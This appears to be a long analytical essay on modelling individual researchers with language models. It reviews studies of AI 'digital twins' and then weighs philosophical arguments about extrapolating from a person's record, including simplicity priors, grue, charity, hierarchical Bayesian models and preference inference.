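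| Questions | Model | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of average answer | $R^2$ for departures from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| the earlier survey of the same people | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| American election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science studies | a Qwen model fine-tuned on 170 other studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

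Comparing a model with the average answer is unfair in one respect. The average requires other people's answers to the same question, and someone with a new question for one researcher usually has none. A language model can estimate what people typically say without asking anybody. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't show how the researcher differs from other people.

People's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. Participants in the earlier survey answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their departures from the average was stable. An earlier version of Ahn and colleagues' paper gave 3% for GPT-4.1 against a ceiling of 54%. Of the 61.2 points, 6.4 reflected a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8 reflected how a particular person responds to a particular question, which is what a model of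 a researcher should capture. The person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of that second part, while the language model, which didn't see the earlier answer, recovered 10%. The model did much better on ten policy questions than on the others, but Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the records lacked information on the other topics or the model failed to use it.

Fine-tuning on people's answers improved the fit without helping on new questions. One fine-tuned version of Qwen explained 7.6% of the personal departures in the 170 studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. A small model without this training explained 1.5% in the 170 studies and 1.8% in the new ones. Choosing between the two by their fit to the 170 studies would have favored the one that did worse on the new studies.

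A few personal details help even less. Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available, and measured how much better the models then predicted that participant's responses. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Nationality is unlikely to matter much in many of the experiments, such as those on telling real words from invented ones, but the details helped no more in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where age should help.

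### Where a longer record helps

Some results are much better. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the option the person had chosen.

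Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and a model that knew only demographics was right 60.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers instead, and 72.8% with both. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the best twins closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency. These twins also agreed with the person more often than with a model that knew nothing about the person (73% against 64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

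The improvement didn't extend to behaviour. Participants also played games for real stakes, such as dividing money with a stranger, and twins given the interview and the survey answers predicted their choices no better than the group average did. Models of a researcher built from essays may have the same problem, because an essay about how to judge research is also a self-report. What a researcher says about proofs may be a poor guide to which proposals they approve.

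In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) also got good results with twins of 500 members of a German household panel, which they tested on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found.

The most likely reason for the difference is how much information the record already contained about the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann took their questions from the same panel as the record. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often implies another. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially repeated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new material in studies unrelated to the original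 survey. Park and colleagues also used a much newer language model, which may explain part of the gap.

### Models built from a person's own prose

A researcher's corpus is mostly prose, and tests with prose have been less encouraging than tests with interviews. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently make the models' answers more accurate than their answers without posts, and longer samples didn't reliably help.

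The models did best for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed near the middle, or they did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. When the experimenters gave GPT-4 a person's trait scores, it was fairly good at answering accordingly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty was probably inferring personality from the posts. All four models are old, and newer ones may infer personality better. But weakness at the extremes would matter a lot when modeling a researcher whose value lies in unusual judgment.

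Guo, Ye and colleagues, in *Individual Turing Test*, built several models of one volunteer from the same archive of more than ten years of private messages. Their methods included fine-tuning on the messages and retrieval, which looks up relevant messages and adds them to the prompt. The volunteer's acquaintances then saw several replies to a message and picked the one that seemed most likely to be the volunteer's. None of the models passed, though they did much better when strangers were the judges. The fine-tuned models were better at everyday chat, where style matters most, while those using retrieval or a memory system were better on opinions and preferences.

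In an older experiment, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same questions to the model and to Dennett. Experts on his work tried to pick his answer out of five and succeeded about half the time, against 20% by chance. When an expert picked a machine's answer, it fit what the expert remembered of Dennett's writings, but it differed from his own answer in wording and perhaps in the view it expressed. So a model can give plausible answers without predicting what the person would say.

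### Researchers' next papers and tastes

The tests closest to the case of a researcher use questions about papers and research ideas. *MirrorMind* (2025) introduces a system that models individual scientists from their publications, and a benchmark for it called Sci-Twin, which covers 200 scientists with 30 to 60 papers each. Half of the benchmark's questions are about whether a scientist has worked on a given concept. The other half are about which of ten summarized papers the scientist wrote next.

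*MirrorMind* picked a scientist's next paper 49% of the time with one language model and 52% with another, compared with 10% by chance. The same language models picked it 37% and 42% of the time with no memory system, so most of the improvement over chance didn't depend on a model of the scientist. Each question includes some of the scientist's recent papers, and their subject alone probably rules out many of the options.

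*MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) tested how well a system could predict the literature that a researcher's next paper would draw on, in over a million cases. The system ranked 2.33 million earlier works using only the researcher's previous papers. A researcher's own history gave better predictions than the histories of others who worked on similar topics, so the papers contain something individual. Predictions were worse for works that the researcher had never cited before, which matter most for a new line of thought. Adding the title of the next paper improved the predictions, but a forecaster wouldn't have that title.

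Both benchmarks test only problems that the author chose. If the researcher who approved proposals with both a proof and a mechanism also writes only papers that have both, predicting those papers can't show whether a model has learned to look for the proof or the mechanism. Predicting withheld verdicts can't show this either. Predicting a paper's subject is also easier than predicting its conclusions.

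*TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) tested judgment more directly. Two PhD researchers each rated how much they liked 2,000 AI-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's ratings for 320 of the requests, then tested whether it could tell which of two ideas from the other 80 requests that person preferred.

| Ratings used for training | Pairs ordered correctly for PhD researcher 1 | Pairs ordered correctly for PhD researcher 2 |
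|---|---|---|
| that person's own | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| the other PhD researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| those of one of three language models | 54–67% | 46–62% |

The models predicted each person best when trained on that person's own ratings, but training on the other person's ratings made the predictions only 2 points worse for one person and 5 for the other. So most of what the models learned was common to both people. The language models' tastes were much further from either person's, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the models trained on the two people's ratings also received a review of the literature.

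Gu and colleagues then used these models to train an idea generator for each person. Each person compared their generator's ideas with GPT-4.1's, without knowing which was which. One preferred the tailored ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce at least 19 about one time in ten and at least 17 about three times in ten, so these human judgments are weak evidence that the generators had learned either person's taste. Neither person compared the generator trained for them with the one trained for the other.

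### Equal scores and different answers

None of these scores shows whether another model with the same score would have given the same answers. In Park and colleagues' study, twins that had only the interview were right 69.4% of the time, and twins that had only the survey answers were right 69.3% of the time. With those scores, a person's two twins could have agreed on almost every question, or disagreed on as many as 61% if they were never wrong on the same one. The actual figure is somewhere in between, since the interview twins were better on topics such as religion and work and the survey twins were better on attitudes. These twins aren't quite rival models, because each had different evidence about the person.

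Kinzinger and Hartmann came closer by building twins of the same people in 60 different ways, varying the language model, the amount of information, its format and whether the model reasoned before answering. They compared the accuracy of these versions. Counting how often equally accurate versions disagreed, especially on questions unlike those in the record, would show how much the record leaves open.

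The experiment could be run on twenty researchers who agree to take part, using everything each of them wrote up to some date. The experimenters would withhold some of each researcher's past verdicts and build 30 models from the rest, varying the method, random seed and sample of papers. The models should also start from several different pretrained language models, because Yang and Park's results suggest that models with the same pretraining share most of their accidental features. The experimenters would then keep only the models that predict the withheld verdicts about equally well. Scoring verdicts rather than wording prevents a model from passing just by imitating the researcher's style.

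Someone other than the researcher then writes two sets of new problems. The ordinary set resembles the corpus. The other set has problems that either separate reasons the researcher has always given together or come from a field the researcher has never written about. The researcher answers both sets before seeing any model's answers, and answers some of the problems again a month later, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

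For each set, the experimenters calculate the disagreement rate $D$, the share of problems on which two models give different answers, averaged over all pairs of models. When two models disagree, at most one of them can be right, so the models' average accuracy is at most $1 - D/2$. For example, if $D$ is 40% on the unusual problems, the average accuracy there is at most 80%. The experimenters can calculate this limit before the researcher answers any of the problems.

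Suppose $D$ is 5% on the ordinary problems and 40% on the unusual ones. Part of the increase could be because the unusual problems are harder, so the experimenters would also need to measure how much models that know nothing about the researcher disagree. If $D$ were instead 5% on both, the experimenters would need the researcher's own answers to tell whether the corpus determines the answers to the unusual problems or the models share a bias that often leads them to the same wrong answers.

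A small version of this experiment could use Gu and colleagues' existing ratings. Their 400 requests come from ten areas, including computing, the life sciences and the humanities. One could train 20 models on a person's ratings of ideas in computing, check that they predict withheld computing ratings equally well, and then compare their predictions for ideas in the humanities, which the person has also rated.

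## Is any way of extrapolating a person privileged?

Suppose someone ran the experiment on twenty researchers and got thirty models of one of them that predicted the withheld verdicts equally well but split over a new problem. Until the researcher answers, the modeller would like to know whether one side has the better claim. A way of extrapolating would be *privileged* if anyone who had read the corpus and reasoned well about it would have to prefer it. A sceptic can argue that no way of extrapolating is:

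1. Rival models make the corpus equally probable.
2. So only the prior can decide between them.
3. Reason alone favours no prior over another.
4. So the corpus and reason together favour no extrapolation over another.

The step from the first claim to the second is hard to fault. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a program that learns to choose as a particular person would. It weighs candidate models of the person by Bayes' rule, so when two fit equally well, only the odds it gave them at the start can favour one over the other. Any other way of choosing between them also relies on something besides fit, and the sceptic can ask what justifies it.

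### How much the corpus can rule out

Rival models fit equally well by definition, so the first premise is true of them. But fewer models are rivals than it may seem, because a model that makes sharper predictions fits better when they come true. Suppose one model says that the researcher with forty verdicts follows the rule "has a proof" 95% of the time, and another says 70%. If all forty verdicts agree with the rule, they are $(0.95/0.70)^{40}$, or about 200,000, times as probable under the sharper model.

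The same effect counts against theories that would have fit almost any verdicts. Someone might state two theories before reading the verdicts, both of which assume that the researcher never slips. In the narrow theory, the researcher goes by exactly one of the four features, each equally likely. In the loose theory, all 65,536 possible rules are equally likely. Two of the four one-feature rules match every verdict, so the narrow theory gives the corpus a probability of 1/2. Only 256 of the 65,536 rules match, so the loose theory gives it a probability of 1/256. The corpus therefore favours the narrow theory by 128 to 1, even if the modeller started out neutral.

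This removes many vague models, but it leaves "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism" exactly tied within the narrow theory. It also gives a theory of four bizarre rules, two of which happen to match the verdicts, the same credit as the theory of four ordinary ones. A theory written after reading the verdicts, so that it implied exactly those forty, would get more credit than either. The modeller can discount that theory only by giving it a low prior probability.

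### Simplicity

Most people who have to choose between two theories that fit equally well pick the simpler one. Computer scientists have made this preference exact. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a prior that roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit its program needs. If $K(m)$ is the complexity of the person-model $m$ and $C$ is the corpus, the odds between two models are

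$$\log_2 \frac{P(m_1 \mid C)}{P(m_2 \mid C)} = \big[K(m_2) - K(m_1)\big] + \log_2 \frac{P(C \mid m_1)}{P(C \mid m_2)}.$$

The last term is zero for rival models, so the model with the shorter program is more probable. This counts against "until 2027", the model of a researcher who drops the demand for mechanisms on a fixed date. Its program has to include the date, and specifying one day in thirty years takes about 13.4 bits. Those bits make the model about 11,000 times less probable than "always", and the code for the second rule lowers its probability further.

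*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this prior as solving the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities. Part of its appeal is a guarantee set out in Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). A prediction's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what then happened, so confident errors produce large losses. If the shortest program for a researcher's real habits has 1,000 bits, a predictor that mixes all the candidate models by their weights, and learns each verdict after predicting it, will lose at most 1,000 bits more than the true model in total. Over 10,000 verdicts, that averages at most a tenth of a bit each. *Law without law* (2017), a physics paper that uses a prior of this kind, adds that when a rule has held so far, future exceptions tend to have a smaller total probability if the rule is shorter to describe.

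The guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity, however. Sterkenburg's proof assumes only that the true model has some weight in the mixture, and the most the mixture can lose is $-\log_2$ of that weight. A prior that favoured complicated people would give a guarantee of the same form.

A more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a short Python program that prints zeros forever and a longer one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, which Neth calls "gruesome", the program that prints only zeros is the longer one. Goodman had raised the same objection to the claim that "green" is simpler than "grue".

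The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*. Anyone can run programs from one language in another by putting a translator in front of them. The translator has a fixed length, so for any two languages $L$ and $L'$ there is a constant $c$ with

$$|K_L(m) - K_{L'}(m)| \le c \quad \text{for every } m.$$

A fixed constant hardly matters for very long sequences of data, but one person's writings may not be long enough. A translator of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of code, and with a constant that large, the theorem allows one language to favour "has a proof" by 1,000 bits and another to favour "explains the mechanism" by as much. The forty verdicts favour a perfect predictor over a coin-tosser by only 40 bits. One verdict on a proposal with a proof and no mechanism shifts the odds by 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits, so it would take about 236 such verdicts, all pointing the same way, to overcome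 a preference of 1,000 bits. Sterkenburg says that the constant is "not innocuous" because the difference can be any size if someone picks the languages after the data are fixed.

Different versions of Solomonoff's prior come to agree if the data go on for ever, except on sequences to which they give probability zero. Neth points out that this doesn't settle what to predict after finitely many observations, and a researcher's career is finite. The long-run agreement is also guaranteed only for the exact prior, which no computer can calculate. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence that defeats it by always making the next outcome the one to which it gives the lower probability. Two computable approximations can fail on different sequences, so they may disagree for ever, and more shared evidence can even increase their disagreement.

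In practice nobody programs in a gruesome language, and in any ordinary one a rule that holds "until 2027" takes a longer program than one that holds "always". But Cohen and colleagues, who suggest a prior based on program length for models of a person, concede that there is no clear standard for choosing the language. Even with an ordinary language, program length is an odd guide to somebody's taste. A fairly short program can check a fully formal proof, while one that recognises a good explanation probably needs to be enormous. A simplicity prior over programs would therefore heavily favour "has a proof" as the researcher's criterion, even though the researcher may well find it easier to recognise a good explanation than to check a proof.

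Scorzato shows that any theory can be made to look simple by gathering everything it asserts into a single invented quantity $\Xi$ and writing the theory as $\Xi = 0$. Similarly, one could define "worthy" as whatever combination of features some bizarre rule approves, and then state that rule as "approve the worthy" in a model of a person. To prevent this, Scorzato admits only formulations that start from quantities people can measure directly. A single direct measurement gives one value with an unbroken range of error around it, such as 20 ± 1 degrees, and never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". This requirement excludes the $\Xi$ trick but allows both "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism", because a reader can judge either from the page.

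### Natural properties

If simplicity depends on the language, perhaps some language is the right one for judging it. The American philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that certain properties are *natural*, meaning that things that share them are really alike, whatever words people use. On this view, green is far more natural than grue, so a description in terms of green is simpler in the sense that matters.

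Lewis applied this to people as well as to stones. Many assignments of beliefs and desires would explain everything a person does, and he thought that a correct interpretation must favour the reasonable ones. For example, it should describe someone as wanting a long life, not as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live for an even number of weeks. On this view, "until 2027" is a bad interpretation of a researcher even though it fits everything they wrote.

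Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, give a reason to favor some extrapolations over others that doesn't rest on intuition about what is natural. They ask which properties we can reliably extend from a sample when the sample is random and the objects would have been the same whether or not they were drawn. Take 1,000 emeralds, 900 of them green and 100 blue, and draw 100 at random. About 90 of the sample will be green, so a person who expects the rest to be 90% green will be about right. If "grue" means green and in the sample, or blue and outside it, then the sample is also about 90% grue. But outside the sample only the blue stones are grue, and they make up only about 10%. Under these conditions, anyone who extends grue will usually be badly wrong.

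Their argument also applies to many gerrymandered properties. Thorn and Schurz find a special advantage for natural properties only when the sample is small. The forty verdicts suggest one reason. There are so many gerrymandered rules that some will fit a small sample by luck, which is less likely with natural rules because there are fewer of them.

A corpus doesn't meet those conditions, though, because the researcher, their editors and their field choose the problems rather than drawing them at random from all problems. As a result, a corpus may contain no proposal that has a proof but lacks a mechanism.

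It is also unclear how anyone would know which properties are natural. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with image-recognition networks that a tiny change to a picture can fool. The features that make the networks vulnerable are "incomprehensible to humans", yet the networks get good results by using them. A model of a researcher might likewise predict well from a pattern in a proposal's wording that no reader would notice, and a modeller who insisted on properties that seem natural to people would discard that pattern.

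Naturalness helps even less when the rival extrapolations all seem natural. Lewis measured how natural an everyday property is by the length of its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as the basic properties of physics. Nobody could write such a definition of "proof" or "explanation", and there is no reason to think that this researcher cares about whichever version of these properties has the shortest definition. People also have unnatural tastes. A reviewer may especially like the kind of paper their old supervisor wrote, though those papers have only their author in common.

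### The fewest changes of mind

In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, the philosopher and computer scientist Oliver Schulte looks for a reason to prefer green that has nothing to do with language or nature. Schulte asks which methods reach the truth efficiently, and counts changing one's mind too often as inefficient.

Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some unknown date and blue from then on. An investigator who says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will change their mind at most once, because the first blue emerald reveals the date. An investigator who starts with "green until 2030" may have to change twice: to "all green" when a green emerald turns up in 2030, and then to "green until 2040" if a blue one turns up in 2040. Likewise, if a researcher might at some point stop demanding mechanisms, a modeller who expects the demand to continue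 needs at most one correction. The number of changes is the same whether the investigator thinks in terms of green and blue or of grue and bleen, since relabelling the hypotheses doesn't alter how often one has to abandon them.

But the result depends on the list of alternatives. A critic, Chart, devised a version of the riddle with a different list, for which the same analysis picks "all emeralds are grue". Schulte accepts this and says it proves the method has no built-in bias towards green. That is a fair defence of the method, but a researcher's writings don't come with a list of the kinds of person who might have written them.

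When the list contains only "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism", the method doesn't favour either as the starting guess. If the researcher never slips, the first verdict on a proposal with just one of the two shows which guess is right, so either starting guess needs at most one revision. Knowing that a wrong guess would be easy to correct doesn't help a modeller predict that first verdict.

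### No free lunch, and the structure of real data

Some theorems in computer science seem to support the premise that reason alone favours no prior. The best known are David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorems* from the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each day whether it will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method, including "always say tasty" and "say the opposite of yesterday", is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong all three times in exactly one, and in between in the other six. Averaged over all the histories, no method beats a coin toss. The 256 rules that match the forty verdicts are another instance, since they split 128 to 128 on every unseen combination.

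Sterkenburg and Grünwald think people have drawn too strong a conclusion from this. Averaging over all histories equally assumes that each is equally likely, and so that past mornings are no guide to future ones. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that no method of learning works. The equal weighting is itself a prior, and Wolpert gave no good reason for it. So a sceptic can't use the theorems to show that all ways of extrapolating a researcher are equally good.

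The sceptic needs only a weaker claim, which is true. For any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. So no method is best for every possible researcher.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the situations people actually meet are not a random sample of the possible ones. Almost all possible datasets have no pattern. If every dataset of a given length were equally likely, at most about one in a million could be compressed by 21 bits or more. Real datasets compress far more than that. They even trained networks designed for photographs on tables about matters such as airline delays, and the networks still learned to predict them. A general preference for simple patterns, which neural networks share, therefore works in many fields.

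This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that learning from data is possible at all. It is a weaker objection to the sceptic's third premise because it relies on experience. Goldblum and colleagues know that real data are structured because they and others have looked. The case for a prior that expects structure therefore rests on reason together with a great deal of evidence from outside the corpus, not on reason alone.

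Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish how well a learner does on a whole problem from how a trained model handles cases unlike its training data, and their argument concerns the first. In the forty verdicts, "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism" are both strong patterns that compress them equally well, so knowing that the researcher's taste has some structure isn't enough to determine which structure it has.

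### Reading the person as mostly right

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could begin to understand a stranger's language. A listener has to assume something about the stranger's beliefs to work out what the words mean, but has to know what the words mean to work out the beliefs. Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, which is to assume that the speaker is mostly right by the listener's own standards. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch, a sailing boat that differs from a yawl in the position of its smaller mast, and says "what a handsome yawl", the friend probably sees the mast correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently.

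There is a strong case for privileging charity, because Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without it. Someone who credited a researcher with mostly false beliefs could no longer tell what the researcher was writing about. Charity also gives definite predictions. If a new problem has a correct answer that the modeller can find, the natural guess is that a competent researcher will find it too.

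A model built this way leaves out a person's characteristic mistakes. Suppose a researcher is right about 80% of the questions in a field, and all the errors come from one habit, such as dismissing any evidence from large tests. A model that always gives the correct answer will match the researcher 80% of the time but mispredict them on every question where the habit causes an error. Peng and colleagues' twins, which correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, had a similar fault. Someone who wants good answers may welcome this, but the result is no longer a model of that researcher.

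A charitable reader in Davidson's sense can allow for errors that are easy to explain, but it is unclear how to apply charity where there is no agreed truth. How to weigh a proof against an unexplained mechanism, for example, is largely a question of values. A charitable modeller who loves proofs will find it reasonable for the researcher to go by proofs, and one who loves explanations will find it equally reasonable for the researcher to go by explanations. Under Lewis's version of charity, the modeller instead asks which attitudes would make sense for someone who has lived this person's life. That is a better question, but answering it requires knowing how lives shape attitudes, which the modeller learns by studying other people.

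### Other people as evidence

A modeller can learn from other people what tends to go together in a person. Goodman gave an example of this kind of learning. Suppose you empty several bags of marbles and find that some contain only black marbles and some only white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you have good reason to think the whole bag is black, though that marble would be weak evidence without the earlier bags. Goodman called a belief such as "each bag is all one colour" an *overhypothesis*. It restricts what one should expect of each new bag.

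Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a model that learns such beliefs from data. They were inspired by an experiment in which people imagined visiting an island and meeting one member of an unknown tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but not that most of it was obese. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 members from each of 20 other tribes. Skin colour was the same throughout each tribe, while obesity varied within tribes, with an average rate of 25%. After one member of a new tribe, the model's estimate was that 99% of the tribe shared that person's skin colour, but its estimate of the obesity rate stayed close to the average. A version that couldn't learn from the other tribes gave an estimate of 75% for both traits.

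The model describes each group by two numbers. $\beta$ is the average share of members with a trait across all groups, and $\alpha$ measures how mixed the typical group is, with low values meaning that most groups are nearly uniform. For given values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, after $n$ observations from a new group, $k$ of them with the trait, the expected share is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta + k}{\alpha + n}.$$

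For a researcher, the "group" is all the proposals they might judge that have a proof and no mechanism, and the "trait" is approval. Suppose other researchers with mathematical training approve 70% of such proposals, so $\beta = 0.7$. The formula then gives 70% for a mathematically trained researcher who has never judged one. A remark about a doctorate in mathematics now affects the prediction, although it didn't affect how well either rule fits.

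The modeller can also learn from other people how much to update on a first verdict. If most researchers approve nearly all of these proposals or nearly none, $\alpha$ might be 0.2, and a single rejection lowers the expected approval rate from 70% to 12%. If most researchers approve some and reject others, $\alpha$ might be 20, and a single rejection lowers it only to 67%. The modeller couldn't have learned from the researcher's own corpus which of these updates is right.

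This kind of evidence is easy to collect. Kemp and colleagues found that if a learner can see only 64 marbles, the best way to teach it that bags are uniform is to show it two marbles from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags would teach it nothing about uniformity. Similarly, someone studying how consistent researchers are should ask many of them for two informative verdicts each, rather than a few of them for dozens.

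The main objection is that this method pulls unusual people towards the average. For example, a mathematically trained researcher might reject every proof without a mechanism, in a field where most people accept some such proofs and reject others ($\alpha = 20$). After ten rejections, the predicted chance of approval is still 47%, and after forty it is 23%. Where the corpus has no relevant verdict, the model predicts what similar people do, but people usually model a researcher for the ways that researcher differs from others.

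Kemp and colleagues reduce the problem with a more elaborate version of the model, which sorts groups into kinds, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, without a preset number of kinds. Given two examples of each of two sorts of object and two sorts of substance, it inferred that objects of one sort share a shape and substances of one sort share a material. A modeller could use the same method to sort researchers into kinds, so that somebody who distrusts unexplained results would be compared with others who do. This helps with anyone who is unusual in a way that others have been.

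The modeller also has to choose whom to compare the researcher with. Comparing them with fellow mathematicians may suggest that they would look for a proof, while comparing them with close colleagues may suggest that they would look for a mechanism. More data about both groups can show which comparison predicts better, but the top level of the model still needs a prior that doesn't come from data. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that the prior can be simple enough that nobody objects to it.

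### When every learner agrees

If every learner one could build gave the same answer to a new problem, that answer might seem privileged. Learners already show some agreement of this kind. Most of the side effects Ye and colleagues found in one language model also appeared in five others.

How strongly agreement among learners supports their answer depends on why they agree. Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and yes and no start out equally likely. If all ten answers are yes, the odds in favour of yes are $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If the models all inherited one bias from the same text, their ten answers are no more evidence than one, and the odds are about 2.3 to 1. Language models that learned from largely the same web pages are probably closer to the second case.

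People can share a bias too. Members of a community that grew up with "grue" would all agree about the next emerald, but their agreement would be no evidence about its color. Agreement among sensible people does give a reason to ignore rivals such as "until 2027" without defending one exact prior, but there is no such consensus on proof and mechanism.

### What evidence about other people can justify

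The sceptic is right that none of the candidate criteria singles out one extrapolation of a researcher from the corpus and reason alone. Simplicity, naturalness and the number of mind-changes count against grue-like rivals only once someone has chosen a language, a list of natural properties or a list of alternatives, respectively. Even then, they either leave natural rivals tied or break the tie for reasons unrelated to the person.

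But a modeller also knows a good deal about other people. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard learning methods by arguing that each takes two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions, and that we can show the method is good relative to those assumptions. Likewise, "go by proofs" may be the right extrapolation for this researcher if people with this training and these habits mostly go by proofs. Whether they do is an empirical question that we can check.

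A modeller could test methods of extrapolation on researchers who have already judged proposals that had a proof but no mechanism. The modeller would hide those verdicts, apply each method to everything else each researcher wrote, and count how many hidden verdicts it predicted correctly. If a method that relies on people with similar training got 75% right and a method that picks the shortest rule got 55%, that would be a good reason to use the first method on a new researcher from the same population.

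A method's success at predicting earlier researchers' verdicts is a reason to use it on a new researcher only to the extent that the new researcher resembles the earlier ones. If no researcher has yet judged this kind of problem, there are no hidden verdicts to test the method against, so the modeller has to assume that methods that worked on older problems will work on this one.

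## Would a complete record of the person's behaviour settle which model is right?

The problem so far has been too little evidence, because a corpus is a small sample of what a person would say. In the example of the forty verdicts, one more verdict on each of the 8 unseen combinations would leave a single yes/no rule, if the researcher made no mistakes. A complete record would be a table of every problem the researcher could face, with the probability of each answer they would give. At most one of several rival models could match the whole table.

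A complete record might still leave some questions about the researcher open. It would contain their answers, but it wouldn't indicate which were mistakes, or what the researcher wanted or meant. Anyone who wants the researcher's judgment without the researcher's errors needs to know those things too.

### One record, many explanations

A second invented researcher approves every proposal that explains its mechanism and every proposal from a well-known author. Of the 16 combinations of features, this researcher approves 12 and rejects the 4 that have neither. One colleague thinks the researcher cares about mechanisms but is sometimes misled by famous names. Another thinks the researcher wants to support well-known people as well as good explanations. Both accounts fit the complete record, but the first colleague considers the 4 approvals with a well-known author and no mechanism to be mistakes,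 and the second doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle this kind of dispute. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so the program has to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong. The usual methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes.

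One is the *reward function* $R$, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it. The other is the *planner* $p$, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including good reasoning, bad reasoning and bias. Together they produce the person's *policy* $\pi$, the action the person takes in each situation:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program has a perfect description of $\pi$, as it would with a complete record. It still has to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward, which is like trying to recover two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6.

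Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. A planner is any function from rewards to policies, so for any policy $\pi$, one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. A researcher's forty-year record of promoting careful work is therefore compatible with a wish that all research be careless.

### The simplest explanations include absurd ones

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't help identify the right one, because three absurd explanations of any person's behaviour are about as simple as an explanation can be.

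In one model, the person is perfectly rational and wanted to do what they did. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In another, the person is perfectly anti-rational and wanted to do anything else. The reward is −1 for what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the last, the person has no goals. Every action has reward 0, and the planner produces the person's behaviour regardless of reward.

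For the second invented researcher, that makes at least five explanations of the same verdicts:

| Explanation | What the researcher wants | How the researcher chooses | Mistakes in 16 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dazzled by fame | explained mechanisms | well, except when the author is famous | 4 |
| wants both | explained mechanisms and well-known authors | perfectly | 0 |
| perfectly rational | each verdict exactly as given | perfectly | 0 |
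| perfectly anti-rational | the opposite of each verdict | always the worst option | 16 |
| no goals | nothing | by a fixed list of verdicts | 0 |

To see why the absurd explanations are so simple, start with any program that describes a planner and a reward for this researcher, however sensible. A few extra lines will run the planner on the reward and recover the behaviour, and a few more will turn the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs. So if the extra lines take $c$ bits, then for every planner and reward that fit the record,

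$$K(p_{\text{absurd}}, R_{\text{absurd}}) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

That includes the simplest pair of all, which therefore beats the absurd ones by at most $c$ bits.

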